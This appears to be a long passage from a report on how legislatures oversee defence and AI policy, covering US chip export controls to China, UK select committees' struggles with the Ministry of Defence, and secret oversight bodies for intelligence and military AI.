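Nvidia announced on 14 July 2025 that the government had promised to license the H20 after all. Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks in which the United States wanted China to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Lobbying probably contributed too, since Huang had been in Washington that month arguing for selling American chips abroad.

Moolenaar objected four days later. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) argued that the H20 was well ahead of anything Chinese firms were mass-producing, and asked the department for a briefing on how it would handle licence applications. In the letter itself, the Select Committee on the CCP (2025) calculated that about 4,550 H20s would meet the US government's definition of a supercomputer. It also cited Lutnick's complaint at his confirmation hearing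 about DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips. Quoting officials' own words to them can be effective, as British committees have found, but here the government kept its decision. In August it went further and agreed to take 15% of the revenue from Nvidia's H20 sales in China.

In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. On the measure BIS uses to compare chips, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. In January BIS issued a rule saying it would consider applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

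The committee could not stop the policy, so it tried to use the rule's own conditions to block the exports. The rule required applicants to certify that the chips would not serve military purposes. The committee argued that the Chinese armed forces used DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek had built with Nvidia's products. In its January 2026 release, the Select Committee on the CCP asked for rigorous enforcement "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether". The argument was clever because no Chinese AI company can easily promise that the army will never use a model it has made public. If Lutnick had accepted it, the rule would have become a ban without being repealed.

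He did not accept it. By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was roughly a quarter of the more than 3.4 million the companies had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 43,000 for Baidu, two of the four companies the committee had named in April 2025.

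Even after approval, Nvidia described its H200 shipments as limited, and by November 2026 it had stopped them. H20 sales were also limited, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. The committee therefore got some of what it wanted, but largely because of decisions by the Chinese government and Nvidia.

### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. It can, for example, rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there over the internet. Export controls apply to the shipment of the chip, so this was generally legal. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to limit such rentals, and the rule took effect three days later.

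According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This measure multiplies the number of calculations a chip makes each second by the length of the numbers it handles. The threshold equals about 760 H200s, compared with the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for direct sale. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.

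Four of those five countries are in South-East Asia, the region the committee had asked Nvidia about in April 2025. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms, of passing Nvidia chips to China. The investigation began in 2024, before the committee's letter, according to a joint statement by Commerce and the Justice Department reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for records on Megaspeed in May 2025, a month after the letter, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June.

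The rule has a similar history. Commerce asked for public comments on remote access in October 2023. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported in August 2026 that a small group in the administration was writing a rule. All of this came before the November scandal, in which Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

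The committee acted quickly once the scandal broke. On 12 November Moolenaar and the chairs of the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees asked Huang and Nvidia's general counsel to appear before Congress, along with Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) shows that they had already asked once. The rule appeared four days later. No agency writes and clears a 132-page regulation in four days, so the letters cannot have produced it, though they may have sped up its release. Commerce had a motive to move fast. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics, and Morrison Foerster describes predictions of "intense congressional oversight" as part of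 the background. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that Commerce also issued the rule without first asking for comments.

The scandal explains the rule's timing better than any committee does, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that Commerce was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. BIS (2026) then described the rule in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. If the announcement is accurate, Commerce, which received most of the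 committee's letters, did not draft the decision the committee liked best.

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" but claimed no credit for it. The committee's next report, on how China acquires AI technology through legal purchases and smuggling, was in the news a day later (*US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial*, 2026), too late to affect the rule's text.

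### Borrowing other committees' powers

Trade explains more of this record than anything the committee wrote. Asked about the delay over Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trade talks do not always prevent new controls, since the remote access rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. But the committee never got the president to give up a sale he had decided to allow. Its publicity and expertise helped most when officials already wanted a control and needed a reason, or political cover, to impose it.

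Members who want more than that have to work through other committees. The figures on H200 licences came from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export-control law and can require Commerce to hand over licensing information. The China committee had to ask the department for a briefing. Huang, whom Nvidia reinstated on 23 November, testified in public on 3 December, but at a Senate hearing, according to PBS News. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports that Moolenaar backed a bipartisan bill on AI chip exports in June. Other committees will decide whether it advances.

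This has worked at least once. In March 2024 Krishnamoorthi and Mike Gallagher, the committee's chair at the time, introduced a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American business. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it within days, and it became law in April. Trump then put off enforcing it for a year while he arranged a sale on terms he liked. The law gave the members far more leverage than a letter would have and made ByteDance negotiate, but the president still controlled the timing.

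Chip legislation faces a similar problem. On 18 November, *ICYMI* (2026), from the Select Committee on the CCP, publicised a television interview in which Moolenaar urged Congress to pass an export-control law. Two days later Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". The administration can now cite its own rule as a reason for Congress not to act, much as the Pentagon could with its policy on autonomous weapons. BIS can also loosen that rule without a vote in Congress, as it did with the H20.

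## Why committees are ignored

President Trump overruled the China committee because he wanted a trade deal with Beijing, and evidence about chips was unlikely to change his mind. Committees usually fail for more ordinary reasons, starting with witnesses who refuse to come.

### When a witness refuses

In Britain, the procedure for a witness who refuses a committee's invitation is slow. The committee first issues a formal order to attend. If the witness ignores it, the House itself can order them to attend, and after that it can only declare them in contempt of Parliament. The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, so in practice the penalty is a formal reprimand. *Memorandum from Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals, House of Commons* reports that clerks strongly discouraged committees from using their summons power because it was "largely unenforceable".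 Evans managed the staff of almost every Commons select committee from 2016 to 2019.

In 2018 a Commons committee invited Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, to give evidence on disinformation, and he declined. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?* recounts that he then refused the committee's formal order to attend. He later refused an order from the House as well. MPs reprimanded him in April 2019, and less than four months later he was the prime minister's chief adviser.

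In 2021 the Commons Privileges Committee proposed a draft bill that would have made it a crime to ignore a committee's summons, with the courts deciding on a fine or imprisonment, according to Wired-Gov. UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts* shows that the government responded in October 2022 and that the inquiry closed in May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for the election. The bill had not become law by then. One respectable argument against it is that witnesses would challenge their summonses and judges would begin to rule on how committees behave.

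The bill would not have solved the most common problem in defence, because committees can summon private citizens but not ministers, and ministers decide which officials appear. In 1986, while investigating the government's leak of a law officer's confidential letter about the helicopter maker Westland, the Defence Committee asked to question five officials. Ministers refused and sent the head of the civil service instead.

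American committees can issue subpoenas, but they need help to enforce them. The full House or Senate can vote to hold a witness in contempt and refer the case to a federal prosecutor, and a conviction can bring up to a year in prison. The chamber can also sue to enforce the subpoena. In theory it can arrest the witness itself, but neither chamber has done so since the 1930s.

Committees struggle to enforce subpoenas against the executive branch because federal prosecutors work for the president. The Justice Department does not normally prosecute an official who withholds evidence on the president's instructions. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro each served four months in 2024 for defying the committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol, but both were private citizens when they refused, and the president was from the other party. A committee can also sue, but a lawsuit takes years,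 and a House subpoena lapses when that Congress ends.

In October 2019, House committees subpoenaed Defense Secretary Mark Esper for records on the military aid that Trump had withheld from Ukraine, and the Pentagon refused to hand over anything. The House made the refusal part of its case for impeaching Trump instead of going to court for the records, and the Senate acquitted him.

### What the ministry keeps back

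A committee can rarely compel a department to produce papers, so it depends on what the department chooses to publish. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy mentioned more than 200 research programmes but did not list them. Drone Wars UK's *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* reports that the ministry evaded members' questions about the programmes, and that Drone Wars UK obtained a list through a freedom of information request.

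The ministry sometimes discloses only a project's name. In February 2026 it named five projects shortlisted in a defence AI competition, including "Autonomous Mission Execution" and "AI Enabled Cyber Defence", according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). When an MP asked what the cyber-defence project involved, the minister, Luke Pollard, replied that such details could harm national security, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Warfare* (2026). The ministry gave this reason for AI projects in general, so although it may be true of a cyber-defence tool, it could also be used to withhold details of a project that was only running late. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military AI Programmes* lists other projects, Omnia and Organon, for which little more than the name is public.

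The UK's 2022 defence AI strategy required every part of defence to respond within six months, either by writing its own AI plan or by covering AI in its other plans. Two and a half years later, the Defence Committee could not tell which parts had done so. Only the Army had published a full AI strategy. The Navy had a "roadmap" and the ministry had an implementation plan, but neither was public.

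Spending became harder to follow too. The ministry stopped producing its yearly report on major projects in 2015 and last published its ten-year equipment plan in December 2023. UK Defence Journal's *Committees blast MOD equipment plan transparency* reports that the chairs of the Defence Committee and the Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether departments spend money well, called the plan's absence an "unacceptable loss of transparency".

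The ministry's answer was to wait for the Defence Investment Plan, which would fund the proposals in the 2025 Strategic Defence Review. It promised the plan for autumn 2025 but missed that date. On 28 January 2026 the two chairs wrote again to ask for a timetable and a date on which they could take evidence, as Naval Today's *UK* (2026) reported. They told the ministry's top official that he could not blame the delay on outside events, "which are unceasing". He replied a week later that he could not yet confirm when committees could take that evidence, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter dated 4th February from Permanent Secretary to Defcom and PAC Chairs* (2026).

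### The June row

By June 2026 there were rumours that ministers would publish the defence plan on Friday 12 June, when the Commons was not sitting, so MPs would be unable to question them until after the weekend's headlines. On 10 June the Speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, told the House that this would be "an utter disgrace". Thomas (2026), in *UK Government’s plan to avoid defence scrutiny branded ‘utter disgrace’*, put the shortfall in the military budget at £28 billion and expected the plan to bring large cuts.

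Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. James Cartlidge, by then the Conservative defence spokesman, asked Pollard to rule out publishing the plan on a day when the House was not sitting. Tan Dhesi, the Labour chair of the Defence Committee, asked him to confirm that ministers would announce it in the chamber. Mike Martin, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, recalled that the defence secretary had promised the committee an early copy. Pollard told all three that the plan would appear before the NATO summit in July, and made no other commitment.

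Ministers published the plan on 30 June, a Tuesday, with a statement in the Commons. The row may have helped to secure the statement, but Friday publication was only a rumour, and John Healey had resigned as defence secretary within days of the row because he thought the money inadequate. MPs did not get the plan first either. Westminster Brief's *Speaker's Statement* (2026) reports that Hoyle complained that day that it had been "all over Sky" while members were still asking to see it.

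Committees had pressed for the plan for months with no visible effect on its date, because the delay came from an argument between the ministry and the Treasury. In the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the Strategic Defence Review, put the gap at about £24 billion over four years. He said that officials "went round that circle three times a week" from September until the announcement. Healey's successor, Dan Jarvis, got another £1.5 billion from the Treasury in about a fortnight, according to Westminster Brief's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026). Healey's resignation seems to have secured more money than all the committees' letters, although £1.5 billion is small in a plan worth £298 billion.

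The plan included £5 billion for drones, nearly £2 billion for the Digital Targeting Web and £100 million for a defence AI taskforce. Committees could examine these sums only once ministers had settled them. They did so quickly. The Defence Committee held a hearing on 7 July, the Treasury Committee questioned ministers the next day with three Defence Committee members sitting in, and the Public Accounts Committee questioned the ministry's top official on 16 July. The witnesses on 7 July were outsiders who had taken no part in writing the plan. They could describe the harm the delay had caused, including companies that had gone bust or moved abroad, but could not explain why ministers had chosen one programme over another.

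The same government was more open about its most secret spending. Defence Nuclear Enterprise (2026) announced that on 4 June the government agreed to seek a new Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear defence programmes. So ministers will accept closer scrutiny in a sensitive field when they can settle the terms in advance.

### Loyalty to the party in power

The Defence Committee sharply criticised the ministry in its January 2025 report on AI, although seven of the committee's 11 members were Labour. The strategy it criticised was a Conservative one, and most of the evidence dated from the Conservatives' time in office, so agreeing with the report did Labour members no political harm. Even Cartlidge, who had been the responsible minister, called it "an excellent report", according to Hansard.

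The June exchange was a harder test because Labour members had to criticise their own ministers. Dhesi did, and asked for a plan with real detail instead of "a few aspirations". Michelle Scrogham, another Labour member of the committee, agreed that it had wanted the plan for a long time. But she then attacked the Conservatives' record and invited Pollard to agree that the plan should suit the present day, "not three years ago". He readily agreed, since her question gave him an excuse for the delay.

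A report that members of every party sign is harder to dismiss, since the minister cannot call it an opposition attack when his own backbenchers have signed it. But to reach agreement, members drop the issues they cannot settle, usually those that divide the parties, and on weapons these can include the most important questions.

In Congress, the majority party in each chamber controls the hearing schedule and, with few exceptions, subpoenas. A senator in the minority, like Ruben Gallego when he asked about the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, can only write letters. *Investigating the President* (Kriner and Schickler 2016) found that House committees investigate the executive much more when the other party holds the White House. The committees have the same powers either way, but members of the president's party share the president's electoral fortunes and see little reason to embarrass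 an administration they support.

### People who leave before the promise falls due

The Lords committee on AI in weapons closed after it reported, and the Commons Defence Committee had left the subject to it. When the government replied, no committee was left to object, and nobody in the Commons was responsible for knowing what the reply said. In January 2025 Helen Maguire, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Emma Lewell-Buck when the government would set out a timetable for acting on the Lords' ethical concerns. Lewell-Buck answered that this was "way above my pay grade" and that she believed the previous government had responded. It had done so 11 months earlier, and had refused to adopt the definition at the centre of the report.

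Permanent committees lose members too. Four different MPs chaired the Defence Committee between September 2023 and September 2024. One stood down after a row over a video he had made about Afghanistan, the next became a minister, and the third left office at the 2024 election. The AI inquiry continued through these changes, and a new committee had to finish it.

Ministers' departures do more damage because their promises are usually personal. Healey signed the letter to staff that promised measurable AI plans across defence, then resigned. Jarvis was defence secretary from June until the change of prime minister that summer, when Wes Streeting replaced him. A new defence secretary can keep such a promise, but no procedure requires him to tell a committee if he drops it. The ministry's idle ethics panel, for which it had not confirmed a chair, shows the same weakness.

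Under the 2019 proposal for a yearly progress memorandum from each department, an official would have had to account for old promises even after the minister changed. That would have helped here, but not where the committee no longer existed.

### Who understands the technology

A Commons committee has a handful of staff. The House of Commons Liaison Committee's 2019 report listed four, one of them a media officer, plus a retired clerk who assisted. For its AI inquiry, the Defence Committee also had one specialist adviser, Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London. The committee was examining the Ministry of Defence, which had its own AI centre and policy unit and a budget of more than £50 billion a year.

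Congress once had much more technical help. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies for committees under a board split equally between the parties. By the 1990s the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year. Its studies drew on panels of outside experts and could take 18 months or more. In 1988 it examined the software for President Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles and found a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war, because nobody could test it under real conditions beforehand. Autonomous weapons now raise a similar concern.

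The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 had promised to shrink it. They cut House committee staff by a third and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in September 1995. Critics thought the office was slow, favored Democrats and duplicated work done elsewhere. The complaint about slowness was fair, because a committee drafting a bill this spring cannot use a study that arrives next year. But committees still needed someone to tell them whether a contractor's claims were plausible, and after 1995 they more often had to ask the contractor or its rivals. Congress never repealed the law that set up the office. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart it, but the final spending bill left the money out.

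The Government Accountability Office has taken over part of the job. In January 2019, after encouragement from appropriators in report language, it set up a science and technology assessment team of about 50 staff. In 2021 it published a framework of questions for auditors to ask about an AI system's governance, data, performance and monitoring. The team's reports are careful and often useful, but it belongs to an audit agency, whose habits are better suited to checking whether a department did what it should have than to judging a technology that does not work yet.

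Britain's equivalent, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, dates from 1989 and is much smaller. It mainly writes briefings of about four pages, including one in 2015 on automation in military operations, and it takes on doctoral students for a few months at a time. Members can read its notes before a hearing, but it lacks the staff to test the ministry's claims. In 2019 the Liaison Committee suggested, as a longer-term possibility, an "Office of Public Evidence" to gather research and check facts for committees.

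### Companies in the witness chair

Committees with little expertise of their own rely on witnesses. Companies that sell AI have much of the knowledge about it, so committees invite them. The Defence Sub-Committee heard 11 witnesses in its AI inquiry. Three spoke for the government, three came from universities and think tanks, and five worked for the companies Lockheed Martin, Leonardo, Anduril, Faculty and Palantir. All five had an interest in the ministry buying more AI, and the committee's report urged it to buy faster and take more risks. The Lords inquiry, which also heard from campaigners and lawyers, mostly recommended limits.

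The sub-committee had chosen to study industrial capacity and leave ethics to the Lords before it called its witnesses. That decision determined both whom it called and what it concluded, so the recommendations cannot be attributed to the witnesses alone. Retired officers and academics with nothing to sell also told it that the ministry was moving too slowly. The sub-committee could usefully have tested this view by calling a witness who thought some of the spending was a mistake.

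Evidence on the wider pattern is thin. The largest study of congressional witnesses, *How Are Politicians Informed?* by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings on every subject, but it ends in 2018, before most of the hearings on AI. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy about the risk of industry capturing regulation. Of these, 15 pointed to companies setting the agenda, though this is evidence only of what informed people fear. Nobody seems to have published a full count of who testifies on AI, with an analysis of whether their testimony affects what committees then do.

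Individual hearings can be lopsided. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* describes one that a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held on 21 May 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce, the free-market R Street Institute and an investor testified, along with one witness for the Democrats, who defended state regulation. Three to one is normal in Congress, where the majority picks most of the witnesses. But this hearing looked like theatre because the full committee had already approved a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws a week earlier, and the House passed it the day after the hearing.

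The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strip out the ban, after governors and state attorneys general from both parties had objected. Even when a committee fills its panel with friendly witnesses, opponents can reach other members in other ways. Capture is more dangerous on technical questions that few people outside the industry follow, such as the testing standard for a drone's target-recognition software, because governors are unlikely to object.

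Critics also complain that members perform for the cameras. American members usually get five minutes each, which encourages them to make speeches and leave their question to the end, and gives a practised witness a good chance of talking until the time runs out. During the June exchange in the chamber, Pollard twice accused opponents of wanting a social media clip, and committee members have the same incentive to seek one.

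A member who wants a video clip still needs a good question to get one, and officials have to prepare for that question either way. Richard Drax's question about whether the ministry was "AI-ready" would have made a good clip. This argument is weaker for hearings like Sam Altman's, where no department had to answer.

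## Overseeing classified military AI

Officials prepare carefully for hearings because the public will be able to read their answers. But the most useful answers about military AI are often secret, such as which systems help to choose targets, how often they are wrong and what would fool them. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who learned that a drone mistakes painted plywood for a tank could use plywood decoys. Legislatures have responded by letting a few members see secret information on condition that they don't disclose it. Britain and the United States differ considerably in what those members can do with what they learn.

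### The Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) was created by an Act of Parliament in 1994, so a British government cannot abolish it without passing another Act. The Justice and Security Act 2013 strengthened it. The prime minister nominates its nine members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then votes to appoint its own members. The committee elects its own chair, and in July 2020 it chose Julian Lewis, although Boris Johnson's government had reportedly wanted Chris Grayling.

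The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, as well as some other bodies, including the Ministry of Defence's Defence Intelligence. The agencies must give the committee the information it asks for unless a minister refuses. The prime minister can also remove passages that would harm the agencies' work from the committee's reports, where asterisks mark the gaps. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, received a finished report on Russia in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after an election and a long delay in appointing a new committee.

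The committee's main weakness in overseeing weapons is its limited access to operations. Under the 2013 Act, it can examine a particular intelligence operation if the prime minister asks it to, if the agencies volunteer the information, or if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and is of significant national interest. Military operations are outside its remit, although it can look at some of the intelligence behind them.

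In 2015 the Royal Air Force killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in a drone strike in Syria, where the Commons had not yet approved air strikes. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) examined the intelligence about the threat Khan posed but not the military side of the strike, and the government withheld the advice that ministers had received before approving it. The committee complained about this in its April 2017 report, so the public at least learned that an important part of the evidence was missing.

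AI for targeting falls on both sides of this boundary. Sorting drone footage with software is intelligence work, but the software becomes part of a military operation once an officer uses its results to order a strike. The ISC could ask how Defence Intelligence tested the software, and the Defence Committee could ask about the rules for using it, but neither could easily trace a single recommendation from the sensor to the strike. The Digital Targeting Web will connect those steps, which will make the division between the committees harder to justify.

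Outsiders can struggle even to learn what the ISC has received. In February 2026 the Commons passed a humble address, a formal motion that instructs the government to produce papers. That June an MP asked whether the Ministry of Defence had given the ISC its correspondence with Palantir, an American company that makes targeting software. According to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), the minister Luke Pollard referred to an earlier statement and to papers the government had already published, without saying yes or no.

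### What other British committees hear in private

Other select committees have no statutory right to secret information, so they rely on closed briefings, in which officials tell members what they will not say in public. The Defence Committee held one with Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the prime minister's representative on AUKUS, a submarine and technology pact with Australia and the United States. The chair thanked him for the briefing when he gave public evidence in November 2025, according to Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025). A closed briefing beforehand can help members decide what to ask in public.

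In a reply published in June 2026, the government made a similar offer to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers. The committee had asked for yearly progress reports and wanted every responsible minister to appear on request. It had also complained that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then in charge of civilian AI, had declined to send a minister. The government offered public sessions "and confidential sessions where appropriate", but insisted on having a say in which ministers would attend.

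A closed briefing has two serious weaknesses. The department chooses what to disclose, and members cannot ask about a system they do not know exists. Members also cannot repeat what they were told, so they cannot hold a minister to an earlier answer. Even a frank briefing informs perhaps a dozen people, most of whom will have left the committee within a few years.

In recommendation 34, the Lords committee on AI in weapons asked the government to give Parliament and its select committees enough time and information to scrutinise AI policy. It accepted that some of the policy would be highly sensitive, but pointed out that Parliament already had ways to handle such material. It wrote that ministers must not use secrecy to "sidestep accountability". The ministry answered that it was already committed to parliamentary scrutiny.

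The committee had just spent a year examining how well that commitment worked. The ministry claimed that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the members wrote that "we have not found this yet to be the case", Drone Wars reported. They also wanted Parliament to have a bigger role in decisions about autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. A more useful reply would have said which committee would see secret material, what kind of documents it would receive and when.

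### A committee for nuclear spending

The government has since proposed this kind of arrangement for nuclear weapons, which is the closest recent British precedent. The Defence Nuclear Enterprise, the network of organisations that maintains Britain's nuclear weapons and submarines, spent £12 billion in the 2025/26 financial year. It also has a protected budget and more freedom than before to approve its own spending, according to Allison (2026) in *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending places much public money*. Tan Dhesi, who chairs the Defence Committee, complained in June 2025 that it took about a fifth of the defence budget but remained "largely outside meaningful parliamentary scrutiny", according to Westminster Brief's *UK nuclear deterrent*.

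The Public Accounts Committee recommended a remedy in 2024, as did the Strategic Defence Review in 2025, but progress was slow. When an MP asked about it that October, Pollard referred to an answer he had given in September, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025). In March 2026 two groups that follow nuclear policy, the Nuclear Education Trust and British Pugwash, argued in *The Compelling Case for Parliament to Scrutinise the UK’s Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026) that the existing Defence Committee should provide that scrutiny.

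The government chose to create a new committee instead. The UK Government (2026) described the plan on 5 June in a letter to Lord Robertson, who had led the defence review and now chaired the Lords committee on international relations and defence. The prime minister would appoint the new committee's members, all of them MPs. They would meet only in private and report their substantive findings to the prime minister and the defence secretary alone. They would publish nothing but an annual summary of their work, and would have to agree its text with the government.

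The plan would help the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament. The office can study secret programmes but needs members to whom it can report the results, and the new committee would regularly receive its reports. Members would also have several years to learn the subject, which members of a special inquiry committee do not have.

The rest of the design is weak. The findings would go to the people responsible for the programme, who could ignore a damning report without anyone else knowing it existed. The committee could not pass a warning to colleagues either. After Lord Robertson wrote to ministers about the plan, Jarvis and Campbell (2026), the new defence secretary and the leader of the Commons, replied that the committee was "not planned to have powers to work with other committees and share information". It could, however, appoint specialist advisers, possibly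 from the Lords.

The committee would also have no basis in statute. The Defence Nuclear Enterprise announcement said that the Commons would have to approve a standing order, one of the House's own rules, to set it up. That is quicker than passing an Act, but a later majority could abolish the committee with a single vote. Its access to papers would depend on a memorandum agreed with the government after it was set up, when its members would have little bargaining power.

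The planned committee had still not been set up by mid-September, when ministers told Parliament that they were "working with Parliament" to establish it, more than two years after the Public Accounts Committee began asking. John Healey had resigned within days of signing the first letter, and *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the government changed again in July. The Public Accounts Committee had urged ministers not to let "the current political uncertainty" delay the work, according to UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*.

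A similar committee for military AI would face an extra difficulty because AI is spread through hundreds of smaller projects, while nuclear spending goes to a few very large ones that auditors can list.

### How Congress sees secrets

Congressional oversight of secret government work mostly dates from the Church Committee. In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. The next month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a temporary committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. Over 15 months the committee documented CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King and the bulk collection of telegrams by the National Security Agency (NSA). Before then, a few senior members of other committees oversaw the agencies informally, and some preferred not to know much.

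The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. By law, the president must keep both "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures. The committees also draft a yearly bill that authorises the agencies' spending, with the secret details in a classified annex. They can therefore cut a programme without mentioning it in public, which the ISC cannot do.

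Members of Congress see classified material because of their office, without security vetting. Their staff, who do most of the detailed work, need clearance, and the executive can limit how many of them learn about a programme.

The president must normally tell both intelligence committees in advance about a covert action, an operation that the government does not intend to acknowledge. In extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice to eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a similarly restricted briefing about an NSA surveillance programme. He could not discuss it with his staff, and he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate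 what he had heard.

The rules on covert action do not cover traditional military activities, so the armed services committees oversee air strikes in an open war. For the most sensitive military projects, these committees rely on a law about special access programmes, which restrict information more tightly than ordinary classification does. The Pentagon must report the cost and progress of these programmes to the armed services and appropriations committees every year, and must normally give them 30 days' notice before starting a new one. The defence secretary can waive some of this reporting, in which case only the chair and senior minority member of each committee receive the information.

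Even a thorough briefing is limited by what the briefer knows. In April 1990 Defence Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress that the A-12, a secret stealth aircraft for the Navy, was on course. By June its builders had admitted to serious delays and overspending, and he cancelled it the following January. Tight secrecy had made it harder for the Pentagon's own staff to see these problems.

The reporting rules are also organised by programme, and an AI tool may not be a separate programme. If engineers add a model that ranks targets to an existing secret programme, the programme's name and budget may hardly change. A committee member could not then tell from the annual figures that software was doing part of an officer's job.

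| | Intelligence and Security Committee | Proposed nuclear committee | US intelligence committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Parliament | Commons standing order | Rules of each chamber, plus reporting duties in law |
| Who picks the members | Prime minister nominates, each House appoints | Prime minister | Party leaders in each chamber |
| Access to papers | Agencies must provide them unless a minister refuses | Depends on a memorandum not yet agreed | President must keep them informed |
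| What the public sees | Reports with passages removed | A yearly summary agreed with the government | Some hearings and reports |
| Control over money | None | None | Drafts the yearly authorisation bill |

### Systems that their operators cannot explain

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, describes what AI adds to this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The first box is national security secrecy, which hides a programme from the public, the courts and most legislators. The second is the AI system. Even officials with full access to the programme may be unable to explain why the software produced a particular answer, because a modern model computes its results using millions or billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand.

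Traditional oversight assumes that someone with access to a classified program understands how it works. A cleared committee member who asks why the military attacked a certain building expects the responsible officer to have had a reason. With an AI system, the officer may only be able to say that the software rated the building highly as a target and that nothing on the screen looked wrong. The lawyers who approved the strike would be in much the same position. The member can therefore get a complete and honest answer and still not know whether the system works.

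A good objection to this is that people also cannot always explain their judgments. An experienced intelligence analyst often cannot say exactly why one photograph looks suspicious. Armed forces deal with this by checking analysts' records, and they can similarly test software on cases where they know the answer. This may let them count a system's failures even if nobody can explain how it works.

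The objection is right about testing, but the comparison with people fails in two ways. A faulty model makes the same mistake everywhere the military uses it, while an analyst with poor judgment affects only their own cases. Engineers can also replace a model overnight, so the test results that members saw in March may describe software no longer in use by May. Both differences are reasons for members to see test results regularly. The results are also usually secret, and outside researchers cannot check them.

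In 2023 Deeks proposed that Congress treat the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat as existing law treats covert action, requiring high-level approval and notice to the committees. This would cover a new use of software even when no new programme existed. Its success would depend on how Congress defined "high-risk", and the executive would probably read any definition narrowly.

Companies may not know how the military uses their AI either. The Pentagon's Maven system, which Palantir supplies, reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude during the war with Iran. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, the model had played in the war's most notorious strike, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026).

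### The school at Minab

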